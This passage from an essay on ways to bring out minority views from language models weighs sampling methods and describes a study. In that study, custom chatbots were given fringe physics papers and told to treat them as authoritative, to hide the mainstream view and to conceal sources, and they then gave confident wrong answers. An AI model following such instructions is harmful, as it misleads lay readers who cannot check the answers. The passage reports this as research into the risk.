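Most of these methods make rare answers more likely whether or not they are correct. Suppose a model gives A in 90% of samples and ten other answers in 1% each, and one of those ten is correct. Doubling the temperature, or setting α to twice β in Slocum and colleagues' method, would raise the correct answer from 1% to about 5%. It would also raise the other nine, all wrong, from 9% to 46% in total. This would help someone who could test every answer find the correct one sooner, but a person who read a single reply would be far more likely to get an unusual mistake.

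Training on expert surveys largely avoids invented answers, but it still restores mistaken expert views along with correct ones.

An unusual mistake can also be hard to recognize. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two custom versions of ChatGPT on GPT-5.1 without retraining the model. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a preprint server for alternative views of physics. One set was about gravitational waves, and the other was about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. They instructed each version to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject.

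Two physicists then gave each answer to 11 questions a mark out of 10. Ordinary ChatGPT's answers got between 6 and 10, while the custom versions' got about 0 to 2. One question was whether a deeper law could explain the fine-structure constant. The physicists' answer was that nobody knows yet. A custom version answered yes and described ten explanations, including one based on the golden ratio and another that treats electrons as knots in space.

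Collins and colleagues conclude that lay readers would have no reason to doubt such answers. This is plausible, but they didn't test any readers. Their evidence is that the paper's non-physicist authors could not have spotted the problem without help. The physicists also knew the established answers and may have known which version produced each reply, but this is unlikely to explain much of the gap in marks, which is too large.

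Collins and colleagues told the model to hide the mainstream view, so their experiment doesn't show that verbalized sampling or diversity training produces answers like these. The custom version described its ten explanations as the shared view "across the literature", though its literature was ten fringe papers. Readers would have needed to know who held these views and what other physicists thought of them, but the instructions ruled out including that information.

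If ten papers and a page of instructions can make a model present fringe physics, the same method with ten papers by respected dissenters could probably make it present their case accurately. The instructions would have to require references and a comparison with the majority view. This method needs no training and bases the answer on positions that specialists have published, but someone still has to choose the papers.

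### Choosing a method for the purpose

The best way to survey a field's opinions is to ask its specialists. If that isn't possible, a tester should ask the model what share of a named group of experts holds each position, and repeat the question several times. Meister and colleagues' comparison suggests that sampling single answers is a poor substitute. Polling simulated respondents is too. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), distributions the model stated directly matched real ones better than votes among personas did. The tester should first try the chosen method on expert polls published after the model's training data ends. If the method misses minority views in those polls, its figures for unsurveyed questions should be given little weight.

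Variety matters more and errors do less harm when a model is generating hypotheses that someone can check. It makes sense to combine verbalized sampling from the tails with follow-up questions, several occupations and more than one model, then remove duplicates. If each idea independently has a 5% chance of working, testing 20 gives a 64% chance of finding at least one that does. When tests are expensive, the number of valid, different ideas matters more than any score for variety. Soft Preference Learning or spectrum tuning may be worthwhile for a laboratory that generates hypotheses regularly.

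When a person cannot check the answer, such as a patient choosing a drug, the model should give the majority view, say roughly how many specialists share it, and then explain the dissenters' best argument and why most of their colleagues reject it. It should not give such a person a randomly chosen minority view. It should name its sources for both sides, preferably from documents supplied with the question. If it cannot find a qualified specialist who holds the dissenting view, it should leave that view out or say that it found no expert support.
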